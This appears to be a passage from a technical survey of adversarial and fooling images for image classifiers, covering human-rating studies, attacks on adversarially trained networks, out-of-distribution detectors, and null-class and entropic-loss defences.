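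The 97% result matters as much as the 3% result. An ordinary attack that changed about 38 pixels left the digit as readable as before, so it had really fooled the network. The distance limit would also have allowed a different digit, but nothing in the attack favored producing one. The usual score is therefore most doubtful for classifiers that resist ordinary attacks at large distance limits. The results for photographs are less relevant to current benchmarks, because an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255 and an $L_2$ distance of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5.

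Choosing a better distance won't easily solve the problem. Pixel distances can also be large between images that look the same to people, since shifting a photograph slightly changes almost every pixel. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, anyone could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. To find out what an altered image shows, an experimenter therefore has to ask people.

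### Attacks that end up drawing the target

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence meant to push attackers into producing images that resemble the target class. An attack is "deflected" if the attacker gets the target label only by producing an image that people would also give that label. The idea came from *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019), which reported that attacks on a capsule network sometimes made an image look more like the target class. Those attacks also succeeded more often when the original and target classes looked alike.

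Their defence pairs a capsule network with a second network that redraws the input from the features of the predicted class. It rejects the input in any of three cases:

- The redrawn image differs too much from the input.
- A version redrawn from another class is closer to the input.
- The classifier gives the redrawn image a different label from the input.

Suppose an attacker adds a faint perturbation to a 4 so that the classifier outputs 3. The redrawn image will often be blurry or still look like a 4, so at least one check is likely to fail. If the attacker adds the visible strokes of a 3 instead, the input and the redrawn image can match, and all three checks can pass.

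To find out whether this happened, Qin and colleagues used SVHN, the set of house-number photographs, and let attackers change each pixel by up to 16/255. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 1,500 images as a digit from 0 to 9, with no time limit. Some of the images came from black-box attacks, in which the attacker builds the image against a separately trained copy of the network. Of the black-box images that fooled the defended network and passed its checks, people read 69.7% as the target digit, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary convolutional network. When the attacker had full access to the defended network, more of the attack images kept their original appearance.

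These percentages are based on images that all five people labelled the same way. If everyone guessed at random, all five would name the target only once in 100,000 images, so the agreement is not due to chance. But Qin and colleagues describe 69.7% as a share of the unanimously labelled images in one place and of all undetected attacks in another. If the first description is right, the true share of deflected attacks could be lower.

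The defence did less well on CIFAR-10 photographs. Qin and colleagues say that the altered images became much harder to identify but did not reliably resemble the target class. If people can no longer see any of the ten classes in an altered photograph, it is an out-of-domain attack rather than a deflected one.

### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, doubted that the evolved images Nguyen and colleagues called unrecognisable are meaningless to people. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some images and asked them to guess each answer. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw 48 of the evolved images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

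The later experiments made the task harder or used other images. Most had about 200 participants. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was high throughout. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) recalculated the results as the average share of images on which participants agreed with the machine.

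The last column below gives a rough estimate, based on this average, of how often people knew the answer. If a person knows a share $r$ of the labels and guesses evenly among $k$ options for the rest, the average agreement is $r + (1-r)/k$, which can be solved for $r$.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns: the machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
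| Evolved patterns: the machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Evolved patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Evolved patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits: guess the machine's wrong digit from nine | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |

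The two ways of counting give very different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches with the machine to count as above chance, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants who had exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants would pass by guessing at random. None of the 335 people in the two tasks with 48 labels agreed with the machine on at least half of the images.

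The average also hides large differences between images. Most people recognised the evolved pattern for "chain-link fence", which looks like one, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns. In the published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone are more cautious about what the results imply and acknowledge that there may be other reasons to doubt that people and machines see alike.

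Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with 200 participants in each. One showed that people's agreement with AlexNet depends heavily on the alternative labels they are offered. AlexNet labelled a picture of a bright orange curve "volcano". If the other options are random objects, a participant can choose "volcano" because of the colour alone. The researchers replaced the random options with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit a glowing orange curve. Over ten such images with four options each, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with the closer ones (chance was 25%). AlexNet had assigned each label with over 99% confidence from 1,000 classes, which included the closer alternatives.

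The choice of images affected agreement just as much. For each of the ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues picked the two evolved images that people had rated most and least like the class. People agreed with the networks well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the networks were equally confident about both. Images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were no easier for people, and agreement on these was slightly below chance when the alternatives were close.

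Another experiment used Nguyen and colleagues' MNIST images, which Zhou and Firestone had left out. Participants chose among the ten digits, so guessing would give 10% agreement. Agreement was slightly above chance for the evolved bars and patterns and indistinguishable from chance for the static. Participants were also tested on new static images for ImageNet, made by following gradients. When asked which of three images matched a label, they were right no more often than chance, and no individual image was matched above chance.

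The original finding still holds for the images and options that Zhou and Firestone used. People can often exclude an unlikely label, and a few evolved images resemble their class. But in the digit experiments, participants couldn't tell from the static which digit the classifier would output.

### Resembling a digit and being one

Guessing the machine's label is a different task from saying whether an image shows a digit, and the definition of a non-digit depends only on what people would say in the second. A participant may correctly guess that the classifier labelled a vertical bar as a 1, because no other digit looks like a bar, but may not think that anyone has written a 1. Zhou and Firestone make the same distinction in saying that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog.

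Agreement above chance therefore doesn't prove that an evolved image fails as an out-of-domain attack. An image could also fail when agreement is at chance. If people saw a clear 3 in an image that the classifier labels as a 5, they would disagree with the classifier, but the image would still show a digit. The MNIST experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which people saw no digit, because participants had to choose one of ten digits for every image.

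Zhou and Firestone also asked participants "What is this?" instead of "What did the machine say?", and the results barely changed. This did not remove the problem either, because participants still had to pick one of 48 labels. Someone who saw nothing in an image had to give some answer, and any slight resemblance could influence which one they gave.

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) avoids part of the difficulty by using two MNIST classifiers. An algorithm generates an image that the classifiers label as different digits, such as a 3 and a 7, so at least one of them must be wrong, whatever people see. Many of the images made with pairs of discriminative classifiers looked meaningless to the researchers, which would make both labels wrong. But someone still has to ask people whether a particular image shows a digit to confirm that both labels are wrong.

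### A test for "no digit"

The studies above suggest a simple procedure for deciding whether an attack has produced non-digits:

1. Mix the attack images with real digits, including some faint or untidy ones, and with noise images that contain about the same amount of ink. Shuffling the pixels of each attack image is an easy way to make the noise.
2. Show the images one at a time, in random order, and ask "Which digit, if any, does this show?" The possible answers are the ten digits and "no digit".
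3. Do not mention a classifier or reveal the target, and set no time limit.
4. Collect answers from several people for every image, and discard the answers of anyone who often misreads the clear digits.
5. Accept an image as a non-digit if a large majority answer "no digit" and hardly anyone names the target. Over the whole set, people should name the target no more often than they do for the noise.

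Raters need a "no digit" answer because they otherwise can't report that they see no digit. Some may also choose it whenever an image looks odd, which would make the attack seem more successful than it is. Their answers to the untidy digits show whether they do this. Their answers to the noise show how often they name the target when no digit is there, whether through carelessness or imagination.

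Raters should not know the target because some evolved images begin to resemble their class once the viewer knows the label. If the experimenter also wants people to guess the classifier's answer, that question should come last. The time limit should give raters ample opportunity to find a digit, because brief viewing makes people easier to mislead. Dujmović and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds and lost less than 10% in accuracy. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle changes can affect what people perceive.

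The number of raters determines how faint a resemblance the test can detect. If a share $q$ of people would see the target in an image, $n$ independent raters will all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. For example, if one person in five would read an evolved bar as a 1, five raters would all miss it 33% of the time and 20 raters only about 1% of the time. Getting that probability below 5% would take at least 14 raters. Five may be enough for static, where nobody is likely to see a digit, but bars and patterns need more.

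Researchers can also use the same answers to check an in-domain attack, since the answers show whether people still read an altered 4 as a 4. When people disagree, reporting the votes is more informative than assigning the image to a single category.

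## Whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to non-digits

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label on images close to the training digits, but does not directly constrain its labels for other images. With the MNIST limit of 0.3 per pixel, the images within reach of one digit fill at most one part in $10^{173}$ of the space of images, and those within reach of all 60,000 training digits fill less than one part in $10^{169}$. A network could therefore resist every small perturbation and still label static as a 7. But perhaps a network can only learn such resistance by relying on the shapes of whole digits, in which case static would no longer fool it either. There is evidence for both possibilities.

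### Gradient ascent against defended networks

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, attacked three MNIST networks published by Mądry and colleagues. One was undefended, and the other two were adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The attack started from faint random noise and took 100 steps of size 0.01 towards each digit. All three networks classified the resulting images as the target digit with 100% confidence, for all ten digits.

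Galloway and colleagues argue that, under this attack, a robust classifier should either give the image low confidence or give high confidence only once the noise resembles a real digit. The defended networks did neither, although some of the digits were almost identifiable, such as a 3, a 4 and a 7 in the images made against one network. Three CIFAR-10 networks gave much the same result. The closest thing to a recognisable object was a little extra blue near the corners of the images for "ship".

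The first layer of the defended MNIST networks may explain why they resist altered digits but still classify noise as digits. Training reduced all but three of its 32 filters to roughly zero and left each of those three with a single non-zero weight. The layer therefore only rescales each pixel and sets low values to zero. If an attacker adds 0.3 to a blank pixel, this removes the change before it reaches the rest of the network. It works well on digits made of blank and fully inked pixels, but it doesn't remove fully inked pixels in a meaningless arrangement.

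Methods other than adversarial training also affect the result. Galloway and colleagues trained small networks without adversarial training, using either strong weight decay or weights that could take only two values. The same attack on these networks produced plausible pen strokes, with confidences between 35% and 78%. Weight decay may partly explain the low confidence, since it shrinks the weights and therefore the gaps between logits.

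A second experiment, from *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor, 2018), avoids that doubt by altering white noise until the network's confidence reaches 100%. The researchers did this with two networks trained on grey versions of the SVHN house numbers, one with weight decay and one without. Every digit was clearly visible in the results from the network with weight decay, but only some were visible, and only faintly, in those from the other. The network with weight decay was less accurate on real house numbers (90% compared with 94%). The experiment covered only one pair of networks, and the researchers judged the pictures themselves, but it suggests that altering noise this way can produce visible digits even when the network has had no adversarial training.

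### The same attack from a different start

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, compared the two attacks more directly. Their attacker knows the whole classifier, including any defence, and starts from an image $x_{\text{out}}$ that belongs to none of its classes. The attacker then looks for an image $x'$ such that

$$f(x') = t, \qquad \lVert x' - x_{\text{out}} \rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

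This is the in-domain attack with a different starting image, and it again uses projected gradient descent, with 100 to 1,000 steps. An out-of-domain attack doesn't need the budget $\varepsilon$. Sehwag and colleagues kept it partly because an attacker may want a logo or a harmless photograph to keep its appearance, and partly to see how close a successful attack image is to an arbitrary image.

The experiments used 11 networks, some newly trained and some borrowed, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, the outside images came from the other two datasets, another photograph collection called VOC12, 10,000 internet photographs and 10,000 images of random noise. The target was either a random class or the one to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the starting image.

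### Why unmodified outsiders give no choice of class

An attacker could try submitting out-of-distribution images without first perturbing them. To test this, Sehwag and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the target, drew 1,000 such images from a source, and recorded an undefended network's average confidence in the target before and after perturbing the images towards it. The table gives the averages for the least and most successful targets.

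| Source of outsiders | Unmodified | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.00 to 0.62 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.01 to 0.29 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| VOC12 photographs | 0.02 to 0.17 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Internet photographs | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.00 to 0.97 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

Random differences between noise images largely cancel in each logit, so the network gives nearly all of them the same label. An attacker who wants a different label could submit a thousand noise images without success. Photographs vary more, but the network is seldom confident about any particular class. An attacker with a very large collection might still find a suitable photograph, since a few may be exceptions to the average.

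The attacker can use the perturbation to choose the class, because the gradient differs for each target. The starting image determines which class scores highest at first, and the attacker then adds a perturbation that makes the chosen class score higher.

Sehwag and colleagues also did this without access to the weights, on Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service. They started with 30 digits, pictures of clothing and noise images, all of which the service labelled "safe". With about 3,000 queries on average, they could move every image into each of the other four classes, such as "explicit" or "gore", at a mean confidence of 0.7. An attacker could use this to flood the human moderators with harmless images.

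### Results on robustly trained networks

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the success rate rose to 100% within a budget of 8/255, whether the attack started from an input inside or outside the classes. With robust training, the success rates for the two kinds of starting input differed. The next table gives the share of attacks that reached a random target.

| Starting images | MNIST, adversarial training, budget 0.3 | MNIST, provable defence, budget 0.1 | CIFAR-10, adversarial training, budget 8/255 |
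|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own test set | 1.5% | 0.6% | 22.9% |
| MNIST digits | (own test set) | (own test set) | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 97.6% | 67.2% | (own test set) |
| ImageNet photographs | 97.2% | 72.1% | 44.9% |
| VOC12 photographs | 99.3% | 68.7% | 54.9% |
| Internet photographs | 95.4% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| Random noise | 100% | 79.0% | 87.9% |

The contrast is greatest on MNIST, where adversarial training stopped almost every attempt to turn one digit into another, but an attacker with the same budget could get almost any photograph or noise image classified as the chosen digit. The model's average confidence on the successful images was about 99%.

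The provable defence comes with a valid mathematical guarantee for each digit it covers. The guarantee applies only to images within the perturbation budget of those digits, so it doesn't cover an attack that starts from a photograph.

On CIFAR-10, images from outside the dataset lost most of their advantage when the target was the least likely class. The success rate was 5.1% from CIFAR-10 photographs and between 4.9% and 12.2% from other photographs and noise. On the MNIST network with adversarial training, by contrast, non-digits still reached the least likely digit more than 90% of the time. The CIFAR-10 figures count any image whose top label is the target, whatever its confidence. Successful noise images had an average confidence of 0.86, so fewer would pass a threshold of 0.9.

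However, an out-of-domain attacker who starts from noise has no reason to keep the perturbation within 8/255. At 16/255, attacks starting from noise reached even the least likely CIFAR-10 class every time, compared with 48.6% of the time from real CIFAR-10 photographs.

One ImageNet classifier, defended with adversarial logit pairing, which later attacks had already broken, showed the opposite pattern. In-domain attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time, but attacks from noise succeeded only 48.5% of the time.

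### Why the starting image matters

With the linear classifier from the earlier sections, whose weights are +0.05 and −0.05, the same perturbation budget can fail on a digit and succeed on static. Clipping could prevent a budget of 0.3 from changing the classification of the 4 to a 9, leaving its score at about −4.

Suppose the attacker starts from static instead, with every pixel drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The score is typically within about 0.4 of zero. About 70% of the pixels can move the full 0.3 in the direction the attacker needs, and the average permitted change is 0.255. The attacker can therefore add $784 \times 0.05 \times 0.255 \approx 10$ to the score, which gives a confidence of about 99.995%. The attack is easier from static because no other class has a large lead and fewer pixels are already at their limits.

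The size of the initial lead fits most of the results for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network's average confidence before the attack was 0.93 on real CIFAR-10 photographs, about 0.75 on other photographs and 0.52 on noise, and the attack succeeded more often where confidence was lower. MNIST digits are an exception, with an initial confidence of 0.81 but a success rate of only 5.1%. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the structure of the digits is responsible. Clipping may contribute, because most pixel values in a digit can change in only one direction.

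### Detectors and an extra class

Sehwag and colleagues also tested two out-of-distribution detectors for CIFAR-10, both of which reject images that the classifier labels with low confidence. They set each detector to accept 95% of real CIFAR-10 images. ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before checking the confidence, rejected more than 78% of the unmodified out-of-distribution images from every source. After perturbations of up to 16/255, it accepted at least 97% of the photographs and digits. It still rejected most of the perturbed noise images, but with a different network it accepted nearly all of them.

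The second detector depends on training that spreads the probabilities evenly for out-of-distribution inputs. It did better, missing at most 47.5% of them, and even an attack with no budget limit didn't get every image past it. The gradients may have given the attack too little information. If so, a better search could get more images past the detector.

Although some defences favour out-of-domain attacks, a check on whether the input resembles a digit can make them harder than attacks that start from a digit. MagNet compares an input with a copy made by an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training images. On MNIST, 32.3% of attacks that started from a digit passed this check and reached their target, while at most 1.2% of those that started from out-of-domain images did. The out-of-domain images differed from their copies by about ten times as much as the check allows. On CIFAR-10,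 MagNet stopped few attacks of either kind, except those that started from MNIST digits.

Adversarial training can also cover out-of-distribution inputs if training includes some. Sehwag and colleagues added a background class to their CIFAR-10 network and trained it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and perturbed versions of them. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the success rate of attacks starting from other ImageNet photographs fell from 44.9% to 7.4%, and of those starting from noise from 88.6% to zero. For VOC12 photographs, it fell only from 54.9% to 36.3%. With a background class for each of four sources, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images dropped by at most 3.1 percentage points. But doubling the perturbation limit raised the success rate for VOC12 to 80.2%, even though VOC12 was one of the four sources.

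### Destroying the image while keeping the label

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, approaches the question from the other direction. The attacker starts with an image that the network classifies correctly, say as a cat, and tries to change it as much as possible while keeping the label:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \geq \varepsilon_l, \qquad f(x') = y$$

Each step follows the gradient that lowers the loss for the original label $y$. If the image is still too close to the original, the projection pushes it outwards to the required distance, whereas ordinary projected gradient descent pulls in images that are too far away. The main experiments use 60 steps.

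An undefended ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 kept the original label every time, with a confidence of almost 1. Five people then labelled some of the images, choosing among the ten classes and "cannot tell". They gave 260 usable answers, including those for a comparison with random noise.

| Minimum $L_2$ distance | People correct | "Cannot tell" | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 85% | 7% | 40 |
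| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 17 |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 19 |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 19 |
| 12 | 9% | 78% | 23 |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 12 |

The last figure is one correct answer out of 12, so the true rate could be as high as about 25%, but the fall from 85% is still far too large to be due to chance. People's failure at this distance is expected, since random noise of the same size reduced their accuracy to 5%, but it is surprising that the network's confidence does not fall too.

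Borji then ran the attack on an adversarially trained network that kept 45% accuracy under projected gradient descent. The attack succeeded on every image. Across the defended and undefended CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between ordinary robust accuracy and resistance to this attack was about −0.02. But almost every attack succeeded on every model, so the models hardly differed in resistance and there was little for robust accuracy to predict.

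A bigger problem with the 100% success rate is that a classifier that always agreed with people would also fail this test, because a photograph of a different cat is far from the first photograph but still shows a cat. The result counts against the network only if people can't recognise the image. The five raters saw only images made against the undefended ResNet-18, so images made against the adversarially trained network might still show the original object. This doubt is stronger on MNIST, where a second network could identify 94% of the altered digits even at the largest distance.

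The study is also a preprint by one author, and it tests few models, including only one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its attack preserves a label, which is easier than reaching a new one. This matters less for an attacker who has examples of every class. To get a non-digit that the classifier labels as a 7, the attacker can start with a real 7 and alter it until it is no longer a digit, while preserving the label.

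### When the attack draws a real member of the class

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same kind of search to make pictures on purpose. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers with an $L_2$ budget, then chose a class $t$ and solved

$$\min_{x'} \; L(x', t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x_0 \rVert_2 \leq \varepsilon, \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)$$

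The starting image $x_0$ is a sample from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real photographs of class $t$. It looks like a blur, but its colours and their rough layout are typical of the class.

After 60 steps, the samples from the ImageNet classifier showed recognisable animals and objects. Santurkar and colleagues chose the published samples at random. They also altered photographs of one class to move them towards another, allowing much larger changes, and the results resembled the new class. The classifier labels such a picture correctly, so the out-of-domain attack has failed in the same way as the deflected attacks on house numbers. This doesn't require an accurate network, since the ImageNet classifier was right on only 45% of ordinary photographs.

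The ImageNet samples did better than BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one numerical measure of quality and worse on another. The Inception Score uses another network to measure whether generated images are distinct and varied, and higher is better. The samples scored 259.0 and BigGAN 233.1. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The samples scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the other network's confidence may overstate how good the samples look, because they are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. They did not ask people to label the samples, so the share that people would recognise is unknown.

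Later work supports the claim that robust training changes the gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, a generator that builds an image by gradually removing noise. With the same random seed and class, a robust classifier led to better pictures than an ordinary one. The diffusion model produces much of the image, so the result is weaker evidence of what a classifier would produce alone.

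*MAGIC* (2022) reports that gradients become more structured as the training budget grows, and mentions two explanations from earlier research. Adversarial training may make a network learn more high-level features, or it may keep the gradients close to the set of realistic images. If the second explanation is right, gradients at an image of static might not become more structured, because static is far from that set.

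### What decides between the outcomes

One obvious difference between these experiments is the limit on how much the input can change. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of at most 1.74, while Santurkar and colleagues allowed 30, about 17 times as much. With the smaller limit, Sehwag and colleagues could get noise classified as the target label, but the change was too small to draw an object over the noise. With the larger limit, the search can continue well after the label has changed, long enough for an object to appear. An attacker who wants a fooling image should therefore stop as soon as the confidence is high enough.

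A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is not small in this sense, because an attacker can raise some grey pixels by 0.3 and lower the rest by 0.3, creating a contrast of 0.6, which is enough to draw a clear digit. Some of the MNIST successes that Sehwag and colleagues counted could therefore look like the target digit to people, and only a test with human viewers could rule this out.

The starting image matters too. The seeds Santurkar and colleagues used already contain the colours of the target class. On MNIST the same method would help the attack even more, because the average of all the 7s is a blurry 7. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa started from noise, which gives no such help, and saw few signs of digits.

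The dataset affects what a network has to learn to be robust. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras under an $L_\infty$ budget. It apparently associated horses with blue sky, and using it to turn a zebra into a horse did not produce a plausible horse. They expect richer datasets to prevent such shortcuts. The pixel cut-off in the MNIST networks looks like another shortcut, since it depends on digits being almost entirely black and white.

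None of these factors fully explains why adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks produced noise in one study and recognisable objects in the other. The studies differed in the starting images, the distance used for training and the search. To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to attack one network from both kinds of starting image, with several budgets, and ask people what they see in the results.

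In the meantime, the attacker has an advantage because they need only one way to fool the network. Even if some searches produce an image that really looks like a dog, a search that starts elsewhere or stops earlier may still fool it.

### Difficulty for the attacker and the defender

The table applies when the attacker knows the weights and the classifier has no separate check on its inputs. The percentages are Sehwag and colleagues' results for random targets.

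| | In-domain attack | Out-of-domain attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, undefended network | Easy: 100% on CIFAR-10 within 8/255 | Easy: also 100% within 8/255, and the attacker may exceed that budget |
| Attacker, adversarially trained network | Hard within the training budget: 1.5% on MNIST and 22.9% on CIFAR-10 | Easy on MNIST: 95% to 100%. Mixed on CIFAR-10: 45% to 88% from photographs or noise, 5% from MNIST digits. A long search may draw the target instead |
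| Defender, undefended network | Hard: the original label is correct, but a small change is enough to lose it | Hard: the network should refuse the image but has no output for doing so |
| Defender, adversarially trained network | Partly solved, at a cost in accuracy and only up to about the training budget | Mostly unsolved: a background class helps, but unevenly across sources and less at larger budgets |

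## Teaching a classifier to reject what belongs to no class

A classifier should reject static, so the defender has to give it a way to reject images and a rule for when to do so. The classifier can learn the rule from examples of non-digits, or it can model the digits and reject anything too different from them. Either way, it must still accept real digits, since a classifier that rejects every image resists both attacks but can't classify any digits.

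### An extra class for non-digits

The most direct defence is to add an eleventh output for "none of these" and train it on images that show no digit. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 of their own evolved patterns to the MNIST training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network and evolved new patterns against it. They then added 1,000 of the new patterns and trained again, repeating the cycle until they had 15 networks.

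| Network | Fooling images in its training set | Median confidence of newly evolved images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 97.42% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 72.52% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 76.13% |
| 10 | 14,000 | 99.48% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 99.15% |

The figures were lower for the fourth and seventh networks but rose again to 97.55% for the fifth and 99.96% for the eighth, so the dips look like differences between individual networks rather than progress. The extra class did not harm accuracy on ordinary digits. Error rates were between 0.83% and 1.01%, compared with 0.94% for the first network.

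On ImageNet, one round of retraining lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. This worked only when the extra class had 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits, which are simple patterns themselves.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed the retrained ImageNet network 70 pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder. It put 45 in the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. They conclude that the network had learned features common to all pictures drawn by pattern-producing networks like Picbreeder's. But people can recognise objects in many Picbreeder pictures, so the extra class was apparently detecting a style of drawing rather than the absence of an object. An attacker could switch to a different style in response, such as static.

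In 2025, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on three ImageNet networks, with 10,000 fooling images in the extra class. They retrained only the final layer of each network. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining.

| Attack and queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, 2,000 | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
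| Evolved static, 50,000 | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 before and 150,000 after | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

SPOOF, which changes one pixel at a time, was allowed three times as many queries after retraining, so the last row does not mean that retraining made the networks easier to fool. Gupta and colleagues raised the limit because confidence was still climbing at 50,000 queries. The row does show that an attacker with three times the queries can reach a median confidence at least as high as before retraining.

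Retraining clearly worked only against evolved static on ResNet-50. Even there, the attack made the target the top label for 35.4% of the classes, and the mean confidence was 16.06%, well above the median, so some classes evidently remained easy targets for the attack.

The AlexNet result for patterns is much weaker than the 2014 result, although the number of queries was the same and the number of fooling images was similar. This is probably because Nguyen and colleagues retrained every layer, while Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which takes less computation. A final layer can only reweight the features that earlier layers compute, so it cannot separate a fooling image from a photograph if their features are similar. The results from Gupta and colleagues are therefore weak evidence of what full retraining would do for a modern network.

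### Choosing the non-digits deliberately

Fooling images from one attack are a narrow sample of the images that show no digit. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, made non-digits without running any attack. Half of the training images belonged to a "null" class, which contained up to three kinds of image:

- uniform random noise
- the average of two different digits, such as a 3 laid over a 7 at half strength
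- a digit cut into square tiles, from 1 to 14 pixels wide, and shuffled

Roos trained 30 networks for each combination of null images and tested them on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. Networks trained with noise alone were only slightly more resistant than those trained without null images. Training with the averages prevented most wrong labels for changes of up to about 0.6 per pixel, and training with the shuffled digits did so for changes of about 0.5 and above. Networks trained with both gave almost no wrong labels at any size of change and still classified about 99% of unaltered digits correctly.

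The networks probably learned so little from noise because it is easy to recognise. The pixel values of a noise image add up to about 392, and almost never to less than 350, while those of a typical digit add up to about 100. A network can therefore learn to reject noise using this sum alone. Such a rule would accept SPOOF's MNIST images, whose 165 altered pixels on a black background add up to at most 165.

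The other two kinds of null image, averages of two digits and shuffled digits, are closer to what an attacker produces. A small perturbation moves MNIST pixels from 0 or 1 to values in between. Averaging two digits also gives intermediate values wherever the digits differ, so a network trained on these averages learns to treat grey pixels as a sign that an image belongs to no class. Shuffled digits have the same black and white pixels as real digits, but in the wrong places.

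The test has two weaknesses. Roos made the altered digits using a separate network that had no null training, so they were not designed to get past the null class, and he did not test projected gradient descent. The networks also rejected nearly every digit altered by more than 0.1 per pixel, although people can read most of them. Rejection is correct for a non-digit, but rejecting a readable 4 only replaces a misclassification with another kind of error.

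### Low confidence instead of an extra class

An extra class requires the network to treat a letter, a photograph and a patch of static as examples of the same thing. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, kept the ten outputs and instead trained the network to spread its probability evenly over them when an image shows no digit. Their "entropic open-set" loss is

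$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \text{ shows the digit } y \\ -\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \log p_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ shows no digit} \end{cases}$$

The loss on the second line is smallest, at about 2.30, when every digit has a probability of 10%. If the network puts 99% on one digit and divides the rest evenly, the loss rises to 6.12. Training on images that belong to no class therefore gives the network a target for them, which ordinary training does not.

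The "objectosphere" loss adds a condition on $F(x)$, the list of numbers that enters the final layer:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ shows a digit} \\ \lVert F(x) \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ shows no digit} \end{cases}$$

The new loss pushes the length of $F(x)$ above $\xi$ for digits and towards zero for everything else. If the final layer adds no constants, an $F(x)$ of all zeros makes all ten logits zero and all ten probabilities equal. Dhamija and colleagues had noticed that ordinary networks respond more weakly to unfamiliar images. In one network, the average length was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The new loss widened the gap, with averages of 76.8 for digits and 2.2 for Devanagari.

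For the main test, the network was trained on MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as the non-digits, and then tested with non-digits from other sources. Each confidence threshold was set so that one non-digit in 1,000 was accepted, and the score was the number of digits that the network both accepted and labelled correctly.

| Source of non-digits | Threshold on ordinary softmax | Extra class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere loss |
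|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 0.0% | 44.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| NotMNIST, letters in printed fonts | 34.0% | 71.8% | 85.8% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.2% | 95.5% | 97.9% | 97.4% |

The zero in the first row means that at least one Devanagari character in 1,000 got higher confidence than any correctly labelled digit. A threshold on ordinary softmax is therefore useless against non-digits drawn with pen strokes, even if they weren't designed to fool the network.

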